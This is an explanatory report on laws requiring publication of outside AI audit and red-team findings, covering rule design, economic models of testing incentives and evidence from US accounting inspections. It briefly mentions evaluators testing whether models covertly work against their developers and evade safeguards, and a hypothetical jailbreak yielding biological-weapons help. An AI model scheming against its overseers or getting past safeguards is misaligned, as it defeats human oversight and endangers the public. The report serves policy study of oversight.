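# Mandatory publication of outside AI audit and red-team findings: effects on developers, auditors and outside monitors

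## What a publication rule is and whom it affects

A publication rule is a legal duty to publish audit or test findings by a deadline, with some redactions allowed. Accounting firms and banks have worked under such rules for decades. Legislators are now extending the idea to companies that build frontier AI, usually called "developers". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art.

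The Singaporean broadcaster CNA reported in September 2026 that developers in the United States have no broad legal duty to tell the public about alarming behaviour found in testing, unless something else triggers disclosure, such as a data breach or a material effect on investors. Outsiders mostly learn what the developer chooses to release and what its contracts with evaluators allow. But starting in 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to publish the report from one kind of audit within 30 days of receiving it.

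A publication rule affects the developer, the auditor who writes the report, and outside monitors, meaning the regulators, researchers, journalists, insurers, investors and customers who act on the published findings. The developer and the auditor know the findings will be published and can change what they do in response. A rule that looks strict may therefore lead to less testing or blander reports, as well as safer systems.

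### What auditors and red teams do

An auditor is an outside body that examines a company's systems or practices and reports a conclusion. In AI, the term includes outside evaluators of models. Four research labs (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026, and their assignments, listed in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, illustrate the work. Apollo will investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), examining both the model's alignment, meaning whether it does what its makers intend, and the monitoring around it. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training.

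Brundage and colleagues divide such work into evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or an organization, and verification, which confirms whether a particular claim is true, such as how much computing power a model took to train. An audit in their sense can draw on both, and it needs evidence from inside the company, such as training records, governance documents and interviews with staff. They propose four assurance levels, based on how much the auditor takes on trust. The best current practice reaches the first level. At the fourth, which is not yet feasible, an auditor could rule out material deception by the company.

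A red-team test is narrower and more hostile than an audit. People or programs try to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI wants outside assessors to test whether its safeguards survive jailbreaks (inputs crafted to get a model past its restrictions) and whether they stop a model from giving real help with cyberattacks or biological harm. The result of a red-team test tends to be concrete, for example that a certain kind of prompt worked on a certain model in 40 attempts out of 100. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one shows only that this team did not find one with the time and access it had.

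A compliance audit checks whether a company did what the law or its own published rules require, not whether its system is safe. A frontier developer publishes many of those rules in its frontier AI framework, a document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, compares the auditors to the accounting firms that check corporate books and reports that California and Virginia have taken first steps towards licensing them. The statutory term for such a licensed or approved private body is an independent verification organization (IVO).

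The audit that Illinois will require is a compliance audit, which checks whether a developer followed its own safety framework. If the framework promises a test for biological-weapons risk before every release, the auditor checks whether the test took place, whether the right executive saw the result and whether the release followed the procedure. A red team tests the model itself, for example by asking it for help with a pathogen and examining the answers. Passing a compliance audit does not show that a model is safe. A developer with an undemanding framework could pass every year with a dangerous model, and a developer with an exacting one could fail over a missing signature. Compliance audits can, however, reveal things that prompting a model cannot, such as whether managers overruled the safety staff.

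### The five choices in a publication rule

Lawmakers who write a publication rule have to decide whether testing itself is compulsory, who publishes the findings, what they publish and when, and what they may redact. If the rule doesn't specify one of these, the developer usually decides.

The first choice in designing a publication rule is whether to make testing compulsory, because without a test there is nothing to publish. A rule can require both an audit and its publication. It can also leave testing voluntary and require publication only of tests that take place, in which case a developer can avoid publication by not commissioning a test. A law might also combine the two, requiring a yearly compliance audit but leaving red-team testing, which is often more revealing, to the developer's discretion.

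The publisher can be the developer, the auditor or a public agency. A developer that posts the report on its own website decides how prominent it is and writes the summary that most people will read. Publication by the auditor better protects its editorial control, which is its right to decide what the report says, subject to agreed redactions. That right can have limits. In the pilot described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the evaluator keeps editorial control but may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. A public agency has no product to sell and can put every company's report side by side, though it may be slower and know less about the subject.

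The published findings can range from a one-line verdict to the full report. Brundage and colleagues want a standard structure that covers the audit's scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The public would get a summarized or redacted version, while boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators would get the full text. The most important item for readers is the scope, meaning the systems, risks, period and evidence that the audit or test covers. Without it, nobody can interpret a clean result, because an auditor who reports no problems with biological risk may not have looked for any.

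A publication deadline needs both a length and a starting point. Thirty days from the auditor's final report can fall months later than thirty days from the discovery of a flaw, because writing and reviewing a report can take months. Many schemes also include a remediation period, the time a company has to fix a finding before it becomes public. OpenAI asks for one in its principles for outside assessors. Under conditional publication, the finding becomes public only if the company does not fix it in time.

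The right length for that period depends on the kind of flaw. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* sets a general limit of 60 days after notice to the developer for security vulnerabilities in publicly available systems, including the most severe jailbreaks. For behavioural flaws such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or deception, Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice, partly because the flaw may be an unsolved scientific problem that the developer cannot fix in the meantime. Delay can also make findings less accurate, because AI systems change constantly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

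Some redaction is unavoidable, since readers could use a working jailbreak if it were printed in full. It is harder to settle which grounds justify a cut, who decides, and whether the published version has to show where material was removed. Grounds such as trade secrets or security are legitimate but can be stretched, and the developer, which knows best what is sensitive, also has the most to gain from cutting too much. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms with OpenAI, which deal with this by ruling out redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

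### How each party may respond

Legislators hope a publication rule will lead developers to fix more problems. Developers may do so after a finding, so that they can announce a repair alongside it, or before the audit begins. Brundage and colleagues expect some fixes before audits, arguing that the prospect of independent review may encourage companies to invest in stronger safeguards earlier in development.

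Developers have cheaper options, however. They can test less, by dropping outside tests that no law requires or by moving the work in-house, where the rule may not apply. They can also keep the test but narrow its scope, by leaving out the unreleased model, granting access to the finished product but not to the training data, or picking the employees whom the auditor may interview. Even where no law compels publication, developers have a large say in such terms. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) pointed to OpenAI's acknowledgement that METR's work there would be less expansive than METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI.) This shows that developers have the means to narrow an audit, though not that a publication rule has led any to do so. Developers can also choose a more lenient auditor. If the developer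 hires and pays the auditor, one known for harsh reports may lose business to one that is not, which is why Brundage and colleagues call for standard terms of engagement that would stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors.

Publication gives auditors a reason to work harder, because an auditor who signs off on a system that later causes a disaster has a public document to answer for. The Transparency Coalition cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which approved the energy company Enron's books and collapsed as a result. Publication can also make auditors too cautious. An auditor who fears a lawsuit from the developer, or from someone the system later harms, may hedge the report so heavily that no sentence in it could turn out to be false. Or the auditor may refuse risky engagements, which would leave the developers most in need of scrutiny with the fewest experienced auditors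 to choose from. Brundage and colleagues propose legal safe harbours for good-faith auditors who follow established best practice.

Publication may let outside monitors act sooner. A regulator with the power to pursue deceptive claims, such as the US Federal Trade Commission, could compare a company's advertising with an auditor's findings while the product is still new. An insurer could raise a premium, and a hospital could postpone a purchase. But these responses depend on the report containing substantive findings. If the published text is little more than a statement that the company "substantially complied", monitors may still rely on it, and if they stop doing their own checks because an audit now exists, they could end up less informed than before.

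These responses are hard to tell apart from outside. Suppose the number of serious findings in published reports falls by half in the three years after a rule takes effect. Developers may have built safer systems, but they may equally have commissioned fewer or narrower tests, or auditors may have started to describe as "areas for improvement" what they used to call failures. Telling these explanations apart requires evidence of how many tests took place, what they covered, who did them and what changed afterwards, which a count of published findings doesn't provide.

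### One finding under different rules

The effects of a publication rule depend heavily on when findings must be published, as a hypothetical case shows. A developer plans to launch a model in two weeks. An outside red team finds a way of phrasing requests that gets the model to answer almost any question about making biological weapons. The trick also works, less reliably, on an older model the developer already sells. Engineers can add a filter in two days that blocks most versions of the trick, but a proper repair will take five weeks.

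If the findings are not published, the managers weigh a three-week delay against a risk that only they and the red team know about. They may well delay. If they launch on time with only the filter, customers and insurers cannot find out, and the red team's contract forbids it to tell them.

If the report is published immediately, customers start asking questions within days, and a launch with the flaw unfixed becomes hard to defend, so the developer probably postpones. But the older model is on sale, and attackers can learn from even a redacted report that a trick of this sort exists, a month before anyone can fix the flaw. The developer may also respond the following year by scheduling its red team for the month after the launch or leaving biology out of the contract.

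Suppose instead that the rule requires publication after a fix, with an outer limit of 60 days. The developer launches on schedule behind the filter, finishes the repair in week five, and has the red team try the attack again. The report then comes out with the flaw, the dates and the result of the second test. Attackers gain little from it. Customers learn that they used a new product with a known flaw for three weeks, but too late to do anything about it. If the repair had taken longer, the report would still have come out on day 60. Conditional publication would have given the developer another reason to meet the deadline, since a timely repair would have kept the matter private, but outsiders would then never have learned of the flaw or the decision to launch.

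The example favors remediation periods because the flaw in it can be fixed. When nobody knows how to fix a flaw, a rule that waits for a fix delays publication until day 60, or prevents it altogether if the rule has no outer limit.

### What evidence there is

As of November 2026, no frontier AI audit published under a statutory audit duty has come to light, and the timing of these duties explains why. Illinois's audit requirement, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as having no analog in California or New York law, does not start until 2028. A separate European audit duty now covers one frontier product, ChatGPT, which the European Commission designated a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT’s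 DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) confirms that the duties for ChatGPT's search function will include independent audits. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* (2026), so a first audit is still to come.

Any statement about how frontier developers will behave under a publication rule is therefore a forecast. It rests on evidence from voluntary practice in AI, where developers choose their evaluators and agree to the terms, and from older rules for other industries and other kinds of software. How far a case applies to frontier AI depends largely on how its rule settled the five choices. Accounting firms must undergo inspection, so their record can show whether they fixed what inspectors criticized, but not whether they would have avoided a voluntary inspection. Outside researchers often find software flaws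 without asking the company's permission, which leaves the company no test to cancel and no scope to narrow. Evidence from software flaws is therefore informative about deadlines but of little use for predicting what developers will do when they can refuse outside testing.

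## Will developers test less if results must be published? A worked model

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied whether companies will tell buyers what they know about a product when no law requires it. They first concluded that companies will, even when the news is bad. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the argument with a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller is not allowed to lie, but can leave the box unlabelled or write that it holds at least six. Buyers will take "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven could have said "at least seven" and charged more. For the same reason, they will assume that an unlabelled box is empty.

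Economists call this process unraveling. Sellers with the best products disclose first, which lowers buyers' opinion of everyone who stays silent. The best of the silent sellers then gain by disclosing too, and this repeats until only the worst stay silent. Paul Milgrom published a version of the argument in the same year. If the argument held for frontier AI, a publication rule would add little, because customers would assume the worst of any developer that kept an audit report to itself.

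Unraveling requires strong conditions, however. The seller must know the product's quality, buyers must know that the seller knows, anyone must be able to check a claim at no cost, and buyers must draw the right inference from silence. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a study of AI markets in which buyers cannot judge quality, notes that unraveling is often incomplete in practice. Makers of healthy food, for example, tended to publish nutritional information voluntarily, while makers of unhealthy food often did not. In AI testing, the doubtful condition is the seller's knowledge, because a developer that has never commissioned an outside test may not know about a flaw, and customers can't easily distinguish ignorance from concealment.

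### Why a duty to publish can discourage testing

In Matthews and Postlewaite's model (*Quality Testing and Disclosure*, 1985), the seller chooses whether to test, and will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect a silent seller of hiding a bad result, so the seller tests to dispel that suspicion. When disclosure is mandatory and everyone obeys, buyers can infer that a silent seller has not tested, so a seller can avoid suspicion of hiding a bad result by not testing.

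Less testing is not necessarily a loss. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguished information that merely reveals a product's value in advance from information that can raise it. He concluded that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to investigate, and that sellers should have to disclose what they learn. (Buyers are different, because they may need the right to keep quiet before they will investigate at all.)

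Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, took a less favourable view of mandatory disclosure. In their model, each firm pays a different amount to learn how harmful its product is. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers can't tell firms that withhold bad results from firms that never tested, which stops the unraveling. Testing is then worth more to a firm than under mandatory disclosure, because the firm can withhold a bad result and because buyers suspect a firm that hasn't tested of withholding one. Mandatory disclosure removes both incentives, so fewer firms test. Some still do, because a firm that knows its product's risk can set a better price.

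Whether society gains overall from mandatory disclosure depends on how much of the benefit of testing goes to the firm. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms usually capture only part of it (exactly half if demand is linear), so they test too little under mandatory disclosure. Letting them hide bad results leads them to test more, which partly makes up for this. Either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better, and Polinsky and Shavell found no simple condition for telling which. A frontier developer probably captures an even smaller share of the benefit, because many of the people a safer model protects are not the developer's customers. That makes a drop in testing more worrying for AI than for most products.

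Polinsky and Shavell also assume that the state can at least sometimes find out whether a firm has tested. They justify this by citing the state's power to issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath. If the state lacked that power, a firm could test in secret, publish a good result and deny that a bad one existed, and the duty to publish would have little effect. An outside audit of an AI system leaves at least a contract and an invoice, but an in-house test may leave no trace outside the company.

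### Whether to test

A small example with invented figures shows how much the details of a rule matter. Suppose a developer has built a system that is sound with probability 0.8 and otherwise has one serious flaw. Neither the developer nor its customers know which. The system is worth 100 to the developer if customers believe it is sound and 40 if they know it is flawed. Untested, it is worth the average, 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 = 88. A test costs c and, for now, always finds the flaw if there is one.

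| Rule | Developer's average if it tests | If it doesn't | Testing pays if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must publish; no repair possible | 88 − c | 88 | 0 |
| May withhold; customers read silence as failure | 88 − c | 40 | 48 |
| Must publish, but can first repair the flaw for 20 | 96 − c | 88 | 8 |
| Must publish before the repair, with a lasting loss of 30 | 90 − c | 88 | 2 |

If the developer must publish and can't repair anything, a test turns a certain 88 into a gamble between 100 and 40 that averages 88. The test costs c and doesn't raise the average, so the developer doesn't test voluntarily, however small c is.

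If the developer may withhold results and customers treat silence as failure, an untested system is worth only 40. Testing still yields 88 − c on average, so the developer does better by testing whenever c is below 48. But this testing doesn't lead to any repairs. At a cost of 30, the developer ends up with 58 instead of the 88 it would have had if customers had accepted that nobody tests. This is the excessive testing that Shavell described, and a publication rule that ended it would save money without making any system less safe.

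The figure of 48 assumes that customers are suspicious of a developer that publishes no results. If they assume instead that nobody tests, silence is worth 88. A developer that tests privately can then publish a pass for 100 or hide a failure and still get 88. That averages 97.6 − c, which exceeds 88 only when c is below 9.6. When testing costs between 9.6 and 48, an industry can settle into everyone testing or nobody testing, depending on whether customers see silence as suspicious or normal. If nobody is testing, a publication rule has no voluntary testing to discourage.

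When testing costs differ between developers, those with bad results can hide among those that did not test, as Polinsky and Shavell describe. Suppose half of developers find testing too expensive. The silent group then consists of that half plus the one in five of the others that failed a test, and a system from this group is worth 80 on average. A developer with a bad result gets 80 by saying nothing, twice what it would get by admitting the flaw. Testing now pays if it costs no more than 16.

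Testing is more useful when the developer can repair the flaws it finds. If the developer can fix the flaw for 20 before the result comes out, a flawed system brings in 100 − 20 = 80. The average return from testing rises to 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 80 − c = 96 − c, so the developer gains by testing whenever c is below 8. The test is also worth 8 to the developer and its customers together, because one time in five it turns a system worth 40 into one worth 100 at a cost of 20. The rule therefore gives the developer the right incentive, as long as a flaw harms nobody else.

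The option to repair flaws also weakens the case for letting developers withhold results. If more than half the developers in an industry are untested, staying silent is worth more than 80 to a developer, so one that finds a flaw does better to hide it than to spend 20 fixing it. A right to withhold results may produce more tests but fewer repairs per flaw found.

If publication comes before the repair, it may cause a loss that the repair can't undo. With a lasting loss of 30, a flawed system brings in 100 − 20 − 30 = 50, so testing yields 90 − c on average and is worthwhile only if c is below 2. More generally, a lasting loss of L lowers this threshold to 8 − 0.2L, which reaches zero when L is 40. The incentive argument for a remediation period, or for conditional publication, depends on avoiding that loss, so it is weaker if customers would forgive a flaw that the developer promptly repaired.

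All these figures assume that the developer starts out knowing no more than its customers, but a developer that has already run in-house tests knows more. Suppose half the developers privately put the chance that their system is sound at 0.95 and the other half at 0.65, which still averages 0.8. Even if they must publish and can't repair anything, a confident developer expects 97 − c from a test, so it will test rather than accept the common price of 88 when c is below 9. Some developers therefore still test voluntarily, and customers again treat refusing a test as a bad sign, marking the remaining untested systems down to 79.

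Polinsky and Shavell mention this possibility in a footnote and argue that it would not change their main conclusion. It matters more for the broader case for mandatory disclosure. According to *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, a duty to disclose produces the ideal outcome when buyers and sellers start equally informed, but not when the seller already knows more.

### How broadly to test

A legislature can keep developers from testing less by making tests compulsory. Polinsky and Shavell accept that mandatory disclosure would not have this drawback if the government could perfectly control what firms investigate, but it rarely can. For example, US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test for fire resistance but not for toxic smoke.

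AI red teams already show a similar pattern. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study, found that when organizations take on regulatory duties, their red teaming often defaults to the minimum set by outside authorities. One case involved testing text generators against lists of sensitive keywords compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor internet content.

Suppose, then, that testing is compulsory but the developer chooses its breadth, s, meaning the chance that the test finds a flaw if there is one. At s = 1 the test misses nothing, and at s = 0.5 it misses half of all flaws. The system fails the test with probability 0.2s, and there is no repair. If customers take any pass at face value and pay 100, the average before costs is

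100 × (1 − 0.2s) + 40 × 0.2s = 100 − 12s.

The full test brings in 88 and the half-strength test 94, so the developer does better with the narrower test even before counting what it saves on the test itself.

The advantage disappears if customers can see s and discount for it. Of 100 systems tested at s = 0.5, 90 pass, and 10 of those are flawed. A pass is therefore worth (80 × 100 + 10 × 40) ÷ 90, or about 93.3. Including the ten failures at 40 each brings the average to 88, and it is 88 for every other value of s too. The developer therefore gains nothing from a broader test and will still choose the cheapest one. It does gain from a broader test if it can also repair flaws before publication. With repairs at 20 each and customers who see s, the average is 88 + 8s, which gives 92 for the half-strength test and 96 for the full one.

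Distrusting every pass is a poor substitute for knowing how broad each test was. Suppose customers can't observe s but know that developers prefer narrow tests, so they pay less for any product that passes. Each developer still gains by narrowing its own test, because a product whose flaws go undetected sells at the price of one that passed. If the law sets no minimum breadth, customers should expect the narrowest possible test and treat a pass as no better than no test.

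How broadly a red team tests depends heavily on its instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that changing the type of harm named in the instructions altered what testers got out of a model about as much as changing the model did. It concludes that nobody can interpret an attack success rate without the instructions behind it. If a published report gave the rate but redacted the instructions, its readers would be like customers who can't see s.

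A theoretical objection to showing readers how a test was designed comes from *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022), which finds that readers never do better, and often do worse, when they can watch a sender gather its evidence. Being watched lets the sender commit to a method that suits it. But the sender in that model can also withhold its findings, which a publication rule forbids, so the objection applies mainly to voluntary tests.

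*Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) also studies sellers that control both the test and its disclosure. It predicts that simple pass/fail tests will dominate such markets, and argues that a social planner could give buyers better information and spend less on testing by raising the standard for a pass. This result and the arithmetic above both support setting a legal minimum for the breadth of compulsory AI tests rather than leaving it to developers.

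### What the example leaves out

The largest omission is harm to third parties. Suppose a flawed system also does damage of 500 to people who neither own nor buy it. A test followed by a repair prevents that damage one time in five, so the test is worth 8 + 0.2 × 500 = 108 to society. The developer will still pay no more than 8. A publication rule narrows this gap only if outside monitors make the developer pay for the damage, for example through fines or lost business. Where the possible harm is catastrophic, the case for compulsory testing is much stronger than the customer's side of the example suggests.

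The example also leaves out liability. Polinsky and Shavell find that their results don't change under a negligence rule, because firms take the care the law requires and then owe nothing. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for harm however careful it was, customers expect full compensation and don't care about the risk, so mandatory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect. That result assumes that the people harmed are customers and that the firm can pay, and both assumptions could be false in a catastrophe.

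According to Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, the risk of being sued for hiding bad news makes firms less inclined to volunteer good news, because silence becomes more reassuring. A developer facing that risk has less reason to commission a test just to publish a pass.

Finally, a developer has its own reasons to know whether its system works, since a flaw may interrupt its service or ruin its next training run. If that knowledge is worth K, testing under a duty to publish is worthwhile even without repair whenever c is below K, so the prediction that nobody tests no longer holds. But K doesn't give the developer a reason to use outside testers. A developer that tests in-house to avoid publication keeps much of K and gives up only the price premium that a credible public pass would earn, which is zero on average in the example without repair.

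### Models of AI audits

Several recent models drop the assumption that a developer makes a single decision about a single flaw. In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026), an AI vendor chooses how open to be to auditing and how much harm to prevent. Business customers then decide how closely to monitor the product, and a regulator imposes penalties when there is usable evidence of harm. The vendor makes itself only as auditable as its customers' purchasing rules require, because further openness costs money and exposes it to penalties. It also prevents less harm than would be best for society. Burnat and Davidson call this combination proxy compliance.

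In the paper's numerical illustration, the chance of harm is 0.60 if the vendor does nothing. Without an independent audit, it falls to 0.37 when customers find it hard to switch vendors and to 0.27 when switching is easier. Adding a strong independent audit brings it to zero. These numbers are not estimates of real effects. The audit in the model works by exposing the vendor to penalties, and the paper warns that a ceremonial audit, or one that the vendor has captured, would add little. This implies that a published report changes a developer's behaviour only if someone with power over the developer can act on it.

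Developers can also respond by fixing what auditors look at. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, model an audit that releases statistics on several kinds of harm, with noise added to protect the people in the data. The noise leaves some statistics more informative than others, and the developer puts more effort into the harms that show up most clearly. In one illustration there are three harms of equal size, but the first matters three times as much to society as each of the others. When the audit covers all three equally, the developer spreads its effort evenly. When the audit concentrates on the first, the developer roughly doubles its effort there and nearly abandons the other two, but total harm, weighted by importance, still falls by about 5 percent. A narrow scope can therefore help, but it does so here because the auditor chose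 it to reduce the weighted total. A developer choosing the scope would have no reason to pick the harms that matter most to others.

Repeated audits give companies more ways to cheat. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026), by Burnat and Davidson, simulates a company that reports a figure in each of twelve rounds while an auditor checks some of them. A company that knows the schedule can report honestly in the audited rounds and inflate its figures in the others. It can also shrink the sample behind a report, since the auditor has to allow for more random error in a small sample. With a reported rate of 40 percent, the auditor's margin is about 3 percentage points for 1,000 cases and nearly 10 for 100, so an exaggeration of 5 points gets through only with the smaller sample. Auditors can undermine the first trick by randomizing the schedule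 and keeping it secret, and block the second by requiring a minimum sample size. The simulation doesn't model what the company gains from cheating, so it can show which tricks could work but not how often companies would use them.

A developer may also run extra tests and report only the good results. In *When to Request Evidence?*, Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez (2026) start from US liver transplants, where centres promptly report changes that raise a patient's priority and delay reporting those that lower it. They find that when a party benefits from such selective reporting, the decision-maker should ask for new evidence more often after a favourable report than after an unfavourable one. If this holds for AI, a regulator would order follow-up tests more often after a clean audit than after a bad one, rather than reward a good record with fewer inspections.

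Even an honestly run test sometimes passes a bad system, and developers can exploit that if they can submit as many models as they like. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) points out that a test with a known error rate encourages providers to submit borderline or bad models when the chance of passing justifies the cost. If the test wrongly clears 5 percent of bad models and the market is worth 100, submitting a bad model is profitable on average at any fee below 5. Publishing every failed attempt would make this strategy less attractive, because each failure would damage the developer's reputation in addition to losing it the fee.

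## Accounting firms: criticism published only if it is not fixed

US accounting firms have worked under a form of conditional publication for more than twenty years. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit public companies. Although these firms are auditors, their position is like that of a developer under an AI rule, because they are the ones being inspected.

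### How the inspections work

The PCAOB inspects firms every year if they regularly audit more than 100 public companies, and at least once every three years if they audit fewer. Firms can't choose their inspectors. A levy on public companies funds the board, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, appoints its members.

Inspectors examine only a sample of each firm's audits. Each year from 2010 to 2013, they examined an average of between 50 and 67 audits per Big Four firm (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). Because they pick audits largely by risk, the share of inspected audits with faults doesn't represent the firm's work as a whole. The PCAOB's *Inspection Procedures* cautions that a report is not a "balanced report card".

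Each report has two parts. Part I describes audits in which the firm gathered too little evidence to support its opinion. The PCAOB publishes this part when it issues the report but leaves out the clients' names. The board chose to omit the names, according to *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass*, a speech by one of its members. The law requires publication but leaves most of the form and content to the board.

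Part II criticizes the firm's quality controls, which are its procedures for training and supervising staff and checking their work. Under the U.S. Code (*15 USC 7214*), these criticisms stay private if the firm deals with them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months of the report. If it doesn't, the board publishes them, as PCAOB's *Remediation* explains.

The board has used this power. *Disclosure effects of the PCAOB part II reports* (Udeh, 2017) drew on 158 published Part II reports from 2004 to 2012. Since the PCAOB issued more than 160 inspection reports a year in the middle of that period, most firms probably had no such criticisms or satisfied the board in time. Outsiders can't tell how demanding the board was, because criticisms that a firm has fixed stay secret. When the board published criticisms of Deloitte in 2011, it said in its *Board Statement Regarding Publication of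 Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms* that it doesn't comment on how it reaches decisions about particular firms.

### Whether clients learn from the reports

If clients learn something useful from published findings, firms with good reports should gain clients and firms with bad ones should lose them. Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the auditors*, tested this with 545 PCAOB reports issued from 2005 to 2007, counting the clients each firm gained and lost over the following 12 months. They compared the results with those for 1,982 reports from an older system of peer review, in which accounting firms reviewed one another. A peer review disclosed faults in quality control and gave an overall verdict of unmodified (a pass), modified (serious faults) or adverse (a fail).

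| Report | Number | Firm had a net gain of clients | Firm had a net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB, no weaknesses | 248 | 21.4% | 10.9% |
| PCAOB, one weakness | 148 | 20.3% | 12.2% |
| PCAOB, several weaknesses | 149 | 32.2% | 34.2% |
| Peer review, pass with no weaknesses | 1,018 | 16.6% | 8.0% |
| Peer review, pass with weaknesses | 900 | 18.1% | 15.1% |
| Peer review, modified or adverse | 64 | 6.2% | 26.6% |

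Firms with bad peer reviews lost clients. Firms whose PCAOB reports listed several weaknesses were more likely to both gain and lose clients, mainly because they tended to be large. Large firms have more client turnover, and inspectors find more faults there because they examine more of those firms' audits. After controlling for size and earlier trends, Lennox and Pittman found no significant link between a PCAOB report and a firm's later market share.

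They then looked at which parts of a peer review had influenced clients. The overall verdict and the faults in quality control mattered most, and the public part of a PCAOB report contains neither. This evidence suggests that the Act replaced a lenient reviewer with a stricter one but withheld the information clients had found most useful.

The result doesn't prove that clients ignore PCAOB reports. In the simplest comparison, firms with clean reports did better than firms with several weaknesses, though the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Only ten of the 545 reports concerned the Big Four. Later research on small firms found that clients, particularly those with independent and expert audit committees, were more likely to dismiss an auditor when inspectors had identified a departure from accounting rules in a client's books. A paper by Aobdia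 and Shroff, summarized in Audit Analytics' *The PCAOB's Effect on Auditor Market Share*, found that foreign firms gained market share after favourable reports but did not lose it after unfavourable ones.

Clients may also be the wrong readers to study. Nathan Lundstrom, a former auditor quoted in the University of Kansas' *Inspection reports expose audit firms to litigation, study finds* (2020), pointed out that an audit is meant to benefit third parties, while the auditor has to keep the client happy. A company's managers may not want a stricter auditor. Lundstrom's research found that published inspection findings increase an audit firm's exposure to lawsuits, so publication can be costly even if the firm loses no clients.

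Lennox and Pittman found that the audit regulator, the PCAOB, also used published peer reviews to decide which firms to inspect first. Among firms with an earlier peer review, 12 percent of those inspected in 2004 had received a modified or adverse verdict, compared with 3 percent of those inspected in 2005 and none in 2006 or 2007.

### Whether publishing the withheld criticisms adds anything

The release of Part II is the clearest test of conditional publication, because the public learns both that a firm had a problem and that it failed to fix it. Nagy (2014) concluded that firms lost market share after their quality-control criticisms became public. Buslepp, DeLisle and Victoravich (2018), in *Does Part II of the PCAOB inspection report provide new information*, re-examined that kind of evidence by comparing market-share changes at firms with and without a release. After controlling for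 changes in the previous year, they found no market-share reaction to the release itself.

Firms lost market share before the board published Part II. Those criticized for how they performed audits lost it after Part I came out, while those criticized for their management lost it after the 12 months had ended but before Part II was published. Buslepp and colleagues concluded that clients already knew what Part II would contain.

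How clients found out is less clear. They may have asked. A firm that has satisfied the board can tell its clients so, and a client may then infer that a firm that avoids the question has not. This would be a small case of unraveling, and it requires a fixed deadline, known to everyone, after which an honest firm has a result to report. If this explanation is right, the deadline can put pressure on a firm even when formal publication comes too late to tell clients anything new.

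The evidence on fees is more favourable to publication. One analysis found that after criticisms of accounting firms became public, the firms' audit fees fell, apparently because their reputations suffered, while the quality of their audits rose.

### How inspected firms changed their work

The best evidence that firms act on criticism concerns their audits of internal controls, the procedures a company uses to keep its accounts accurate. An auditor that finds a serious weakness in these procedures must issue an adverse opinion. The Big Four gave adverse opinions to 10 percent of clients in 2005 and 1.9 percent in 2010. The SEC suspected that auditors were missing weaknesses, and in 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to concentrate on audits of internal controls.

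DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, tested whether accounting firms issued more adverse opinions on internal controls after harsher inspection reports. They used 13,933 opinions from 2010 to 2013 and measured harshness as the share of a firm's inspected audits in which inspectors had criticized its work on internal controls. They allowed for lasting differences between firms and for changes that affected every firm in a given year.

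Harsher reports led to more adverse opinions. The predicted chance that a client would later receive an adverse opinion was 2.0 percent if inspectors criticized 2.7 percent of the audits they examined, and 5.2 percent if they criticized 38.5 percent. Criticism of other kinds of audit work had no such effect, which suggests that firms were responding to the inspectors' specific findings.

DeFond and Lennox found little sign that firms issued more adverse opinions just to please the inspectors. Companies that later had to correct their accounts received more adverse opinions after a harsh inspection, so at least some of the extra opinions were deserved. Audit fees also rose, as they would if firms were doing more work, although the increase was clear only at the firms inspected every year. Firms that had issued more adverse opinions before an inspection did not get a milder report. The journal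 version (2017) reports the same conclusions but notes that earlier research had found little evidence that inspections improve US audits.

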